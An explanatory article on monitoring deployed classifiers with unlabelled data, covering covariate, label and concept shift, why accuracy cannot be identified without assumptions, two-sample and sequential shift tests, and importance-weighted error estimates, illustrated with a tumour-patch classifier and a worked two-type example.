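# Detecting model failures in deployment with unlabelled data: domain adaptation under distribution drift

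## What unlabelled deployment data can reveal

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as tumour or healthy tissue. Before release, developers estimate its error rate by running it on evaluation data, which are examples labelled with the correct answers. After release, it receives deployment data, which have no labels. The error rate on evaluation data is a good estimate of the error rate on deployment data as long as both datasets come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, researchers call this distribution shift, or drift when the difference develops over time.

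The technical literature calls evaluation data "source" data and deployment data "target" data. The terms come from domain adaptation, the study of how to adapt a model from one setting to another. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to fit a model to the new setting. Monitoring uses the same kinds of data to find out how well a released model is performing, without changing it.

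Unlabelled inputs are easy to get because a working system already collects them. Labelling them can require expert work, such as a pathologist studying a slide, or waiting for an outcome. For example, nobody can check a prediction that a patient will die within fourteen days until the outcome is known.

### A tumour classifier in a new hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets in which training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. In one, a model trained on photos from some camera traps has to identify animals in photos from others. In another, a model trained on older satellite images has to classify newer ones. Every example is annotated with its domain, such as the camera, the region and year, the reviewer or the hospital it came from. Some of the datasets test the model on domains that were not in the training data, while others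 keep the same domains and measure performance on the one where the model does worst.

Researchers who study monitoring often use the hospital dataset, a variant of an earlier collection named Camelyon17. It holds about 450,000 small square images, or patches, from 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model decides whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. The labels come from tumour outlines that pathologists drew by hand. Three hospitals supply the training data and a fourth supplies the tuning data. Koh and colleagues kept the fifth for the final test because its patches looked the most different from the rest.

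Their standard model, a network with no prior training on other images, classified 93.2% of patches correctly in the hospitals it was trained on, 84.9% in the fourth hospital and 70.3% in the fifth. Random guessing would get 50%, because they balanced every part of the dataset so that half the patches contain tumour. Harder patches don't seem to explain most of the drop at the fifth hospital. When Koh and colleagues moved a single slide from that hospital into the training set, accuracy on its other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

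Without labels from the fifth hospital, a team deploying its model there would have a growing archive of unlabelled slides and a measured accuracy of 93.2% on held-out patches from the first three hospitals. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) adds unlabelled data to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, including 600,030 patches from the fifth hospital. The paper's reason is that institutions such as hospitals accumulate such data during normal operation.

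### Changed inputs, more errors, wrong answers

What a team can learn from unlabelled deployment data depends on which of three questions it asks: whether the inputs have changed, whether the error rate has risen, or which individual answers are wrong.

We can detect a change in the inputs without labels by comparing one set of images with another. In Camelyon17, the images clearly differ between hospitals because laboratories stain their tissue differently, which changes the colours. But comparing images alone doesn't show how the shift affects a particular model, and a shift that ruins one model can barely affect another. In results from 2021, Sagawa and colleagues tested three versions of the tumour classifier on the fifth hospital. Plain training gave 70.8% accuracy. Training with random alterations to the images, including colour changes that mimic differences in staining, gave 82.0%.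 A version that learned first from the unlabelled patches and then from the labelled ones reached 91.4%. The hospital and the shift in its images were the same each time, so a test that compared only the images would have given the same result for all three models.

Even the random seed, the arbitrary starting number for a training run, can affect accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained their standard model ten times, changing only the seed, and accuracy in the fifth hospital varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Some of those models did well everywhere, but they point out that the training and tuning data gave no reliable way to identify them beforehand.

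The team usually wants to know whether the deployed model's error rate has risen. A shift that raises it is called harmful, and many shifts do not. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within fourteen days, then tested it on later half-year blocks of patients. The patients changed over time, but the model's performance hardly dropped. A monitor that raised an alarm at every change in the records would have sent hospital staff looking for a failure that had not happened. Several of the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues ran for comparison raised alarms more often than their own.

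WILDS gives a biased picture of how often distribution shift lowers accuracy, because it includes a dataset only if the shift substantially harmed a standard model's performance. It leaves out other real shifts that were examined, such as driving scenes from new locations and product reviews from other categories and years, because accuracy barely changed. A monitor that raises an alarm on every WILDS dataset therefore has a high detection rate (the share of harmful shifts it catches), but its false alarm rate (the share of harmless shifts it flags) is still unknown.

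Identifying which individual answers are wrong is the most demanding task. A complete list of the wrong answers would also give the error rate, but an estimate of the rate can be correct without identifying any of them. If an estimate correctly puts accuracy in the fifth hospital at 70%, a pathologist with time to re-read 30 patches out of every 100 still does not know which 30 to choose. A method can even get the rate exactly right while flagging 30 patches on which the model was correct, because every missed error offsets a false flag. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) divides earlier methods into those that judge the correctness of each answer and add up the judgments, and those that estimate the overall error without judging any single input.

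Many papers also study how to detect changed inputs one at a time, by deciding whether each comes from the training distribution. The model can still be right about an unfamiliar patch or wrong about a familiar-looking one.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

To say when the unlabelled patches settle the error rate, it helps to have some notation. Let x stand for an input and y for its correct answer. Write p for probabilities in the evaluation data and q for probabilities in deployment. Then p(x) is how common an input is before release, p(y) is how common an answer is, and p(y|x) is the chance of an answer given the input. The joint distribution of inputs and answers splits in two ways:

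p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Two of the standard kinds of shift come from holding one factor still and letting the other move.

**Covariate shift** means the mix of inputs changes, so q(x) differs from p(x), while the chance of each answer given an input stays the same, so q(y|x) = p(y|x). For example, the new hospital might send more slides from a part of the lymph node where tumours are hard to make out, but any particular patch is as likely to contain tumour as before.

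**Label shift** means that the proportions of the correct labels change, so q(y) differs from p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, if a hospital treats more advanced cancers, a larger share of its patches contain tumour, but tumour tissue and healthy tissue each look as they did before.

**Concept shift** means that the correct answer for the same input changes, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). For example, if pathologists agreed on a new rule for very small clusters of tumour cells, they could label the same image patch as tumour instead of healthy.

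Label shift usually changes q(y|x) as well as q(y). In a hospital with more cancer, for example, an ambiguous patch is more likely to be cancer. Under label shift, this change follows from the change in q(y) through Bayes' rule, so a single set of class proportions accounts for all of it. Under concept shift, q(y|x) can change independently of q(y). It can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, in which case the deployment inputs are indistinguishable from the evaluation inputs, however many errors the model makes.

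### One set of inputs, several error rates

Suppose a model receives only two types of input, A and B, which are equally common in the evaluation data. The correct answer is "yes" for 90% of A and 20% of B, and nothing else in the input helps predict it. The model answers "yes" to every A and "no" to every B, so it is wrong on 10% of A and 20% of B, and its evaluation error is 15%.

In deployment, A falls to 30% of inputs and B rises to 70%. No correct answers arrive. Has the model got worse?

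Under covariate shift the model still errs on 10% of A and 20% of B, and only the mix has changed:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 3% + 14% = 17%

The same figure results from multiplying each mistake in the labelled evaluation data by its importance weight, q(x)/p(x), which is 0.6 for A and 1.4 for B.

For label shift the calculation has to run from answers to inputs. Out of every 100 evaluation inputs, 55 have the correct answer yes (45 of type A and 10 of type B) and 45 have the answer no (5 of type A and 40 of type B). So type A makes up 82% of the yes cases and 11% of the no cases, and label shift keeps those two percentages fixed. Let r be the share of yes cases in deployment. Type A has to come out at 30% of all inputs:

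0.818 r + 0.111 (1 − r) = 0.30, which gives r ≈ 0.267

The model misses a yes case whenever it is of type B, which is 18.2% of them, and gets a no case wrong whenever it is of type A, which is 11.1% of them. The deployment error is then

0.267 × 18.2% + 0.733 × 11.1% = 4.9% + 8.1% = 13%

The same deployment data, 30% A and 70% B, imply that the model has got worse under one assumption and improved under the other. If concept shift is also possible, the data are consistent with any error rate. The model would always be right if every deployed A now had the answer yes and every B the answer no, and always wrong if these answers were reversed.

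| | Correct answer yes, among A | Correct answer yes, among B | Correct answer yes, all inputs | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 90% | 20% | 55% | 15% |
| Deployment, covariate shift | 90% | 20% | 41% | 17% |
| Deployment, label shift | 73% | 7% | 27% | 13% |
| Deployment, concept shift | anything | anything | anything | 0% to 100% |

Collecting more deployment inputs does not help. Even a million would only make the estimate of type A's share more precise, and the calculations above already treat that share as exactly 30%.

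### When the error rate can be identified

Garg and colleagues turned this difficulty into a theorem. They grant the monitor far more than it would have in practice: complete knowledge of the evaluation distribution, labels included, and complete knowledge of how common every input is in deployment. Their Proposition 1 is that, for an arbitrary classifier, this knowledge identifies the deployment accuracy if and only if it, together with the assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible q(y|x). ("Identifies" means that only one value of the accuracy is compatible with everything known.)

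One direction is easy, because once q(y|x) has only one possible value, we can compute any classifier's error by averaging over the deployment inputs, as in the 17% calculation.

For the other direction, suppose two different versions of q(y|x) both fit everything known. They must differ on some inputs that occur in deployment. We can then build a classifier that outputs no wherever the first version gives yes a higher chance than the second does, and yes wherever the first version gives it a lower chance. At each of these inputs, the classifier's output is less likely to be correct under the first version than under the second, so its error rate is strictly higher if the first version is true. The data cannot determine which error rate is correct.

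Covariate shift and label shift form such a pair in the A/B example. The chance of yes is higher under covariate shift for both types (90% against 73%, and 20% against 7%), so the proof's classifier outputs no on everything. Its error is the share of yes cases, which is 41% under covariate shift and 27% under label shift. This gap is 14 points, compared with 4 for the original model.

Measuring the accuracy of arbitrary classifiers without labels requires knowing q(y|x). Anyone who knew q(y|x) could replace the deployed model with the best possible classifier, which gives the most probable answer to each input.

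It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Any such method computes its estimate from labelled evaluation data and unlabelled deployment data. Given the same data, it returns the same estimate (or, if it involves chance, the same distribution of estimates), even though the true figure may be 17% in one world and 13% in the other. The guess with the smallest worst-case miss is the midpoint, 15%, which in this example is the figure the developers had before they collected any deployment data.

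Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with two overlapping bell curves in place of A and B. They state that the covariate-shift and label-shift errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. The last step of their derivation has the wrong sign, and with the sign corrected the two errors can be equal. In the A/B example, if the correct answer were yes for 10% of B instead of 20%, the model would err on 10% of each type, and both assumptions would give a deployment error of 10%. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the two errors differ.

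The slip still shows how much the theorem depends on the word "arbitrary". The proof chooses the classifier last, as a worst case, whereas a developer monitors one particular model, which learned from data and whose mistakes may follow a pattern. If that pattern carries over to deployment, the model's error rate may be recoverable even though q(y|x) is not. Garg and colleagues rely on something like this for their own method, which predicts accuracy from the share of deployment inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They acknowledge that it too must fail under some shifts. The theorem implies that any method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data needs an assumption, which in practice often goes unstated.

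### What the inputs can say about the assumptions

Unlabelled deployment data can help a little in choosing the assumption, because it can sometimes rule out label shift. In the A/B example, type A makes up 11% of the "no" cases and 82% of the "yes" cases, so its share of any mixture of the two must lie between 11% and 82%. If type A fell to 5% of deployment inputs, label shift alone could not explain the change. Covariate shift is compatible with any mix of A and B, so unlabelled data can neither rule it out nor confirm it.

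Assuming covariate shift also lets us put an upper bound on the rise in the error rate, which is weaker than an estimate but sometimes still useful. Nguyen and colleagues show, as one step in a proof, that if the correct answers follow the same rule as before, the error rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. That distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. In the A/B example it is 20 points, so the error rate in deployment is at most 35%. The bound holds for any classifier, but it is loose here, and it gives no information once the inputs have changed completely.

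Nguyen and colleagues define deterioration as a higher error in deployment than in training, whatever the cause. To connect that definition to something they can compute without labels, they assume that the true labelling is the same before and after release. Their guarantee therefore does not cover concept shift, which any method without labels has to exclude in some form.

Label shift does not fit the tumour classifier in its fifth hospital. The proportion of tumour patches does not change, but only because Koh and colleagues balanced the dataset so that half the patches from every hospital contain tumour. In a clinic, the two classes are typically very unequal. The stain also changes the look of both tumour and healthy tissue, so q(x|y) differs from p(x|y). Covariate shift seems more plausible, because a pathologist would presumably mark a given patch the same way wherever it came from.

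But an unchanged p(y|x) helps only for inputs that the evaluation data contain. Garg and colleagues' definition of covariate shift requires overlap, meaning that whatever occurs in deployment can also occur in the evaluation data. If the evaluation patches all come from the first three hospitals and none has the fifth hospital's colours, there are no labelled mistakes in those colours to reweight. The cap on harm doesn't help either, because the two sets of images barely overlap.

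One possible solution is to ignore the colours. Garg and colleagues show that the estimates remain valid if x is replaced with a summary h(x) that keeps everything relevant to the correct answer, provided that the assumptions about the shift hold for h(x). For tissue, a summary might record the shape and arrangement of the cells but leave out the stain. Two hospitals could overlap on that summary even though their raw images do not. However, someone still has to find such a summary and establish, without any labels from the fifth hospital, that removing the colour discarded nothing relevant.

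## Detecting that the inputs have changed

The standard tool for detecting a change in the inputs is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For monitoring, one set is the evaluation inputs, without their labels, and the other is the deployment inputs. The null hypothesis is that p(x) = q(x).

### A two-sample test, step by step

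The first step is to reduce each input to a few numbers. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton point out in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that a popular family of tests loses much of its power when inputs have many dimensions. The second step is to compute a statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the two reduced datasets are. Some difference always appears by chance, so the third step is to set a threshold that the statistic would rarely exceed (typically 5% of the time) if nothing had changed.

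In the A/B example, the model answers "yes" to every A and "no" to every B. Suppose a team reduces each input to that answer. It compares 100 evaluation inputs (50 yes, 50 no) with 100 deployment inputs (30 yes, 70 no). Of the 200 answers together, 80 are yes, so if nothing had changed we would expect about 40 yes and 60 no in each set. Pearson's chi-squared test squares each gap between the actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

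(50 − 40)²/40 + (30 − 40)²/40 + (50 − 60)²/60 + (70 − 60)²/60 = 8.33

If the inputs had not changed, this number would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 8.33 about 0.4% of the time. The 0.4% is the p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large when the null hypothesis is true. Because the model has not changed, a change in the distribution of its answers must come from a change in the distribution of its inputs.

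### Choosing what to compare

Using the model's own outputs as the reduction is called black-box shift detection. Lipton and other colleagues had proposed it earlier in 2018, and its justification assumes label shift. A model's confusion matrix shows how often it gives each answer for each correct answer. If that matrix is invertible, any change in the mix of correct answers must also change the mix of the model's answers. The A/B model answers yes to 82% of the yes cases and 11% of the no cases, so when yes cases become rarer, yes answers do too. If a model answered yes to half of each, its matrix would not be invertible, and its mix of answers would stay the same however the mix of cases changed.

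There is no such guarantee outside label shift, because inputs can change without changing the outputs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct such a case for any method that compresses the inputs, but they speculate that it is very unlikely to occur unless somebody is trying to fool the detector.

The "hard" version of black-box shift detection compares the model's final answers, as above. The "soft" version compares its confidences, one number per class. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for evaluation and deployment inputs. A cumulative distribution gives the share of inputs whose confidence falls below each value. With ten classes there are ten tests, which makes a false alarm more likely. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the 5% level by ten, and the team reports a shift only if at least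 one p-value is below 0.5%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers jointly. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared statistic is

MMD² = (average k between two evaluation inputs) + (average k between two deployment inputs) − 2 × (average k between an evaluation input and a deployment input)

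If both sets come from the same distribution, inputs are as similar across the sets as within them, and the statistic is close to zero. To set the threshold for detecting a change, the team pools the inputs, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the statistic, repeating the random split many times. This permutation test shows how large the statistic gets when the sets differ only by chance.

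A team can also train a domain classifier, a second model that predicts whether an input came from evaluation or deployment. Rabanser and colleagues train it on half of each dataset and test it on the other half. If the inputs haven't changed, it can do no better than chance. On 100 held-out inputs, half from each source, it must get at least 61 right for the result to differ from chance at the 5% level.

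### Which reduction worked best

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They created shifts by adding noise, rotating and moving the images, making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and removing examples of one class. They varied the strength of most shifts and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%), drew between 10 and 10,000 deployment images, and repeated everything over five random splits of the data. For some of the methods, the table gives the share of shifts detected, whether or not the shifts were harmful.

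| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidences, one test per class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model's answers, chi-squared test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, one test per pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Outputs of an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

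Reducing each image to the model's confidences worked best overall. With MMD, an untrained autoencoder worked best, which is a network with random weights that compressed each image to 32 numbers. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, presumably because half of them are used to train it.

The label-shift theory behind the soft version explains little of its success. Removing examples of one class was the only pure label shift among the simulated changes, and the confidences detected it just 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Moderate rotation, movement and zooming, which the theory doesn't cover, were detected 67% of the time with 100 images and 100% with 10,000. The size of the change probably matters more than whether the theory covers it. Each class makes up about a tenth of the data, so even removing one entirely leaves most of the data unchanged.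 Weak noise was detected only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, particularly when there are few inputs or only some are unusual. With 100 images, the soft version detected a quarter of the shifts that affected 10% of the data.

### Why a detected shift is not a failure

In the A/B example, type A fell from 50 to 30 of every 100 inputs, and the test statistic was 8.33. It would also have been 8.33 if type A had risen to 70. Under covariate shift, the model errs on 10% of A and 20% of B, so the fall raises its error from 15% to 17%, while the rise would lower it to 13%. The statistic measures how far the mix has moved, but not whether it moved towards inputs on which the model errs more often.

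*Failing Loudly* shows that a detectable shift may or may not reduce a classifier's accuracy. In COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from different angles, Rabanser and colleagues put half of the viewing angles in the evaluation data and the other half in deployment. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected moderate rotation, movement and zooming of MNIST digits, where accuracy fell further as more images were affected.

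With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to matter. *Failing Loudly*, for example, reports a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set. A pixel-level comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the paper's check for harmful shifts classed the difference as harmless.

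To check whether the shift is harmful, the team ranks the deployment inputs by how confidently the domain classifier assigns them to deployment. A person labels the top-ranked inputs, and the team measures the deployed model's accuracy on them. Low accuracy suggests that the shift is harmful. The method needs correct labels, but Rabanser and colleagues found that they could approximate the deployment accuracy well by labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs.

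However, the inputs at the top are not a representative sample. If type B has become more common, they will all be type B, and the team will measure an error of 20% when the true figure under covariate shift is 17%. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, remarked that the part on harmful and benign shifts was not very developed. Detectron and D3M are later attempts to test for harm without labels by looking for models that disagree with the deployed one.

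### Comparing explanations instead of inputs

Some false alarms come from features that the model ignores. If a hospital changes how it fills in a field that has no effect on the model's predictions, a test on all the inputs will raise an alarm. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) propose comparing explanations of the predictions, meaning how much each feature contributes to each prediction. They measure these contributions with Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total among the players who produced it. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. An ignored feature has a coefficient of zero, so it contributes nothing however much it changes.

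The detector is a domain classifier trained to separate old explanations from new ones, where an explanation is the set of feature contributions to a prediction. If it cannot separate them, the features are affecting the model in the same way as before. The contributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of explanations.

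The method can detect changes that tests on single features miss. In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues introduced a correlation of 0.2 between two features without changing the distribution of either. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, tests on each feature separately showed no significant difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

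But a change in explanations can also be harmless. Mougan and colleagues describe a model that correctly predicts the sum of two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the features swap ranges, the explanations change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. The model is as accurate as before, as long as the correct answer is still the sum. Mougan and colleagues say that their method does not overcome the impossibility results for predicting a model's decline, including that of Garg and colleagues.

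### What happens when the test runs every day

A deployed model keeps receiving inputs, so a team will want to repeat its test. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on any one day. Over 100 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the team should expect about five.

Repeating a test as data accumulate causes a similar problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a series of zeros and ones and calculated an ordinary lower bound on its average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound kept to that error rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

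The Bonferroni correction would fix the first problem by running each of the 100 daily tests at the 0.05% level. Each day's evidence then has to be much stronger, and evidence from earlier days doesn't count. If monitoring has no end date, the team must divide the total allowed error rate among infinitely many tests. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the hundredth test gets about 0.006% of that total. The resulting bounds were looser than those from a method designed for continuous monitoring.

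Such methods are called sequential tests. One kind, the test martingale, treats testing as betting. A bettor starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis before each new observation. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair, so the bets gain nothing on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the money ever reaching c dollars is then at most 1/c. A team that raises an alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, no matter how long it monitors or how often it looks.

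A conformal test martingale bets on p-values. It scores how strange each new observation is and ranks that score among the earlier ones to get a p-value. If the data still come from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 over evenly spread p-values. An unusual observation with p = 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Nine observations in a row with p = 0.05 would turn one dollar into 28 and set off an alarm.

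A confidence sequence gives a similar guarantee for an estimate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence provides a new interval after every observation, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore check each new interval and stop whenever it likes.

### Sequential tests for harm

A sequential test of the inputs controls false alarms about whether the inputs have changed, but it will still fire on harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead track the model's errors, which means that they need the correct answers for at least some deployment inputs, though the answers may arrive late. From the labelled evaluation data they calculate an upper bound on the evaluation error. From the deployment labels they calculate a lower bound on the average error so far, using a confidence sequence.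 They raise an alarm when

lower bound on deployment error > upper bound on evaluation error + tolerance

The tolerance is the rise in error the team will accept. In one simulation, 1,000 evaluation examples put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error, and the tolerance was 5 points. With these margins, the A/B model, which starts at 15% error, would trigger an alarm only once the lower bound passed 22.5%, so a rise to 17% would count as harmless.

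The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it covers concept shift too. It requires only independent observations and a measure of error with a fixed maximum. On corrupted MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, moving the digit within the frame was the only corruption that consistently set off the alarm, though to a person it looks like the least serious one.

Averaging over the whole deployment makes the method slow to notice a late change. If a model runs for 1,000 inputs at 15% error and then jumps to 30%, its average error reaches 22.5% only after another 1,000 inputs. A team can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every time step, but that takes more computation and gives a weaker guarantee, one on the average time to a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another procedure for detecting the change itself,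 with a shorter expected delay when the error rises more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still tests the average error since deployment against the error under normal conditions.

### Replacing the labels with an assumption

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt this approach to deployments where no labels arrive. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. Its estimates are often poor, so they use them only to flag inputs where the error is probably high. On labelled data, they choose the thresholds that catch the most high-error inputs while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In deployment, they track how many inputs are flagged.

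Instead of using labels, the method assumes that false flags do not make up a larger share of all inputs in deployment than in evaluation. Suppose that 10% of evaluation inputs are flagged, made up of 8% that the model gets wrong and 2% that it gets right. If 20% of inputs are flagged in deployment, the method subtracts the 2% and gives a lower bound of 18% on the model's error rate, before allowing for sampling error. If the model is right on all the extra flagged inputs, the alarm is false, and the unlabelled data would not reveal this.

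Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly. When they reintroduced groups of people, houses or days that they had mostly left out of training, false flags usually made up less than 25% of all flags, but in some cases reached 40%.

They also tested the method on US census data, where models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted whether people in other states and later years earned more than $50,000. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied directly to the estimated errors, detected 1%, and 19% of its alarms were false. The 1.9% is a share of alarms, so unlike the false alarm rate, it depends on how many of the shifts were harmful.

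Assuming label shift can also make up for the lack of labels. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) relies on this assumption to look for a change as data arrive, though the assumption would not suit the tumour classifier.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) return to conformal test martingales and try to make them insensitive to mild shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas had shown the need for this when they found that the martingales behaved much the same under slow harmless and slow harmful drift, even with labels used to score each observation.

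WATCH runs two martingales. The first uses only the inputs and detects when they change. After it detects a change, the system starts estimating importance weights, which adjust the evaluation data to match the new mix of inputs. The second martingale scores inputs together with their correct answers and tests whether the new observations fit the reweighted evaluation data. Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift if only the second martingale raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct if both do.

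The second martingale needs deployment labels, so WATCH makes no assumption in place of them. Its null hypothesis is that p(y|x) has stayed the same and the estimated weights are correct, which can hold even when the error has risen. If type B became more common in the A/B example and the weights were correct, WATCH should raise no alarm even though the error would rise from 15% to 17%. Prinster and colleagues accept this because the models they monitor output a range or set of possible answers, and the same weights can be used to widen it so that it still contains the correct answer at the intended rate.

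WATCH detected changes in the relationship between inputs and answers faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. On three tabular datasets, it raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the sequential test, under the same 1% limit on false alarms. A later revision corrects the theorem behind WATCH's general guarantee by adding the condition that an observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The null hypothesis that WATCH tests in practice meets this condition, so the experimental results remain valid.

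Without deployment labels, only the first martingale can run. It controls false alarms over any length of time, but it can detect only that the inputs have changed.

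## Reweighting evaluation results to match deployment

Under covariate shift, a team can use its labelled evaluation data to work out how a change in the inputs affects the error rate. The model's chance of getting each kind of input wrong stays the same, so the team only has to weight each evaluation example by how much more or less common inputs like it have become.

### The weighted error estimate

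Write ℓ(x, y) for the model's loss on an input x with correct answer y: 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The deployment error is the average loss in deployment, and we can rewrite it as an average over the evaluation distribution:

deployment error = Σ q(x) · q(y|x) · ℓ(x, y)

= Σ q(x) · p(y|x) · ℓ(x, y)

= Σ p(x) · p(y|x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x, y)

The second line uses covariate shift to replace q(y|x) with p(y|x). The third multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires overlap, because p(x) can't be zero anywhere that q(x) is positive. What remains is the evaluation error with each example's loss multiplied by its importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). With n labelled examples, the estimate is

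(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

In the A/B example, where the weights are 0.6 and 1.4, this gives the 17% found earlier.

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) traces the general reweighting method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson on sampling from finite populations. Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied it to covariate shift in 2000, to fit models rather than evaluate them.

### Estimating the weights

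The team doesn't know p(x) or q(x), so it has to estimate the weights from its two sets of inputs. Estimating each density separately and then dividing works poorly when inputs have many dimensions, so most methods estimate the ratio directly.

A domain classifier of the kind used in shift tests can supply it. Suppose a team pools n_e evaluation inputs with n_d deployment inputs and trains a classifier h(x) to give the probability that an input came from deployment. Among the pooled inputs of kind x, we expect the numbers from deployment and evaluation to be in the ratio n_d · q(x) to n_e · p(x). If h is accurate, h(x)/(1 − h(x)) equals that ratio, so

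w(x) = (n_e / n_d) · h(x) / (1 − h(x))

For example, there might be 1,000 evaluation inputs (500 of type A and 500 of type B) and 2,000 deployment inputs (600 of type A and 1,400 of type B). Of the 1,100 pooled inputs of type A, 600 came from deployment, so h is 54.5% and the odds are 1.2. Multiplying by 1,000/2,000 gives the weight of 0.6. For type B, the odds are 2.8 and the weight is 1.4.

A shift test only needs the classifier to beat chance, but reweighting needs its probabilities to be accurate. Accuracy matters most when h is close to 100%, where a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the weight.

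Kernel mean matching chooses weights, without a classifier, to match the average features of the evaluation inputs to those of the deployment inputs. A kernel defines the features. In effect, the method minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the reweighted evaluation inputs and the deployment inputs. Suppose the only feature is whether an input is of type A or type B, and type A makes up 50% of the evaluation inputs but 30% of the deployment inputs. Each type A input then gets a weight of 0.6, and each type B input gets 1.4.

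The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) adjusts a formula r(x) for the ratio to make r(x) · p(x) as close as possible to q(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It does this by maximising the average of log r(x) over the deployment inputs while holding the average of r(x) over the evaluation inputs at 1. For A and B, it maximises 0.3 log r_A + 0.7 log r_B subject to (r_A + r_B)/2 = 1, which again gives r_A = 0.6 and r_B = 1.4.

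The methods agree here because there are only two kinds of input and we can count both exactly. With images or text, the weights depend on which classifier, kernel or formula we choose, and Chen and colleagues point out that a good choice is hard to find in high dimensions.

### When a few examples carry the estimate

Even exact weights can give an imprecise estimate. Suppose one type of slide scanner produced 1% of 10,000 evaluation examples but produces 40% of the deployment inputs. Each of its 100 examples gets a weight of 40%/1% = 40, and each of the other 9,900 gets 60%/99% ≈ 0.606.

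The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give roughly the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 10,000² / (100 × 40² + 9,900 × 0.606²) ≈ 610

So the team's estimate from 10,000 labels is about as precise as one from 610. Even 610 overstates the precision of the part that covers the scanner, which accounts for 40% of deployment but has only 100 labels.

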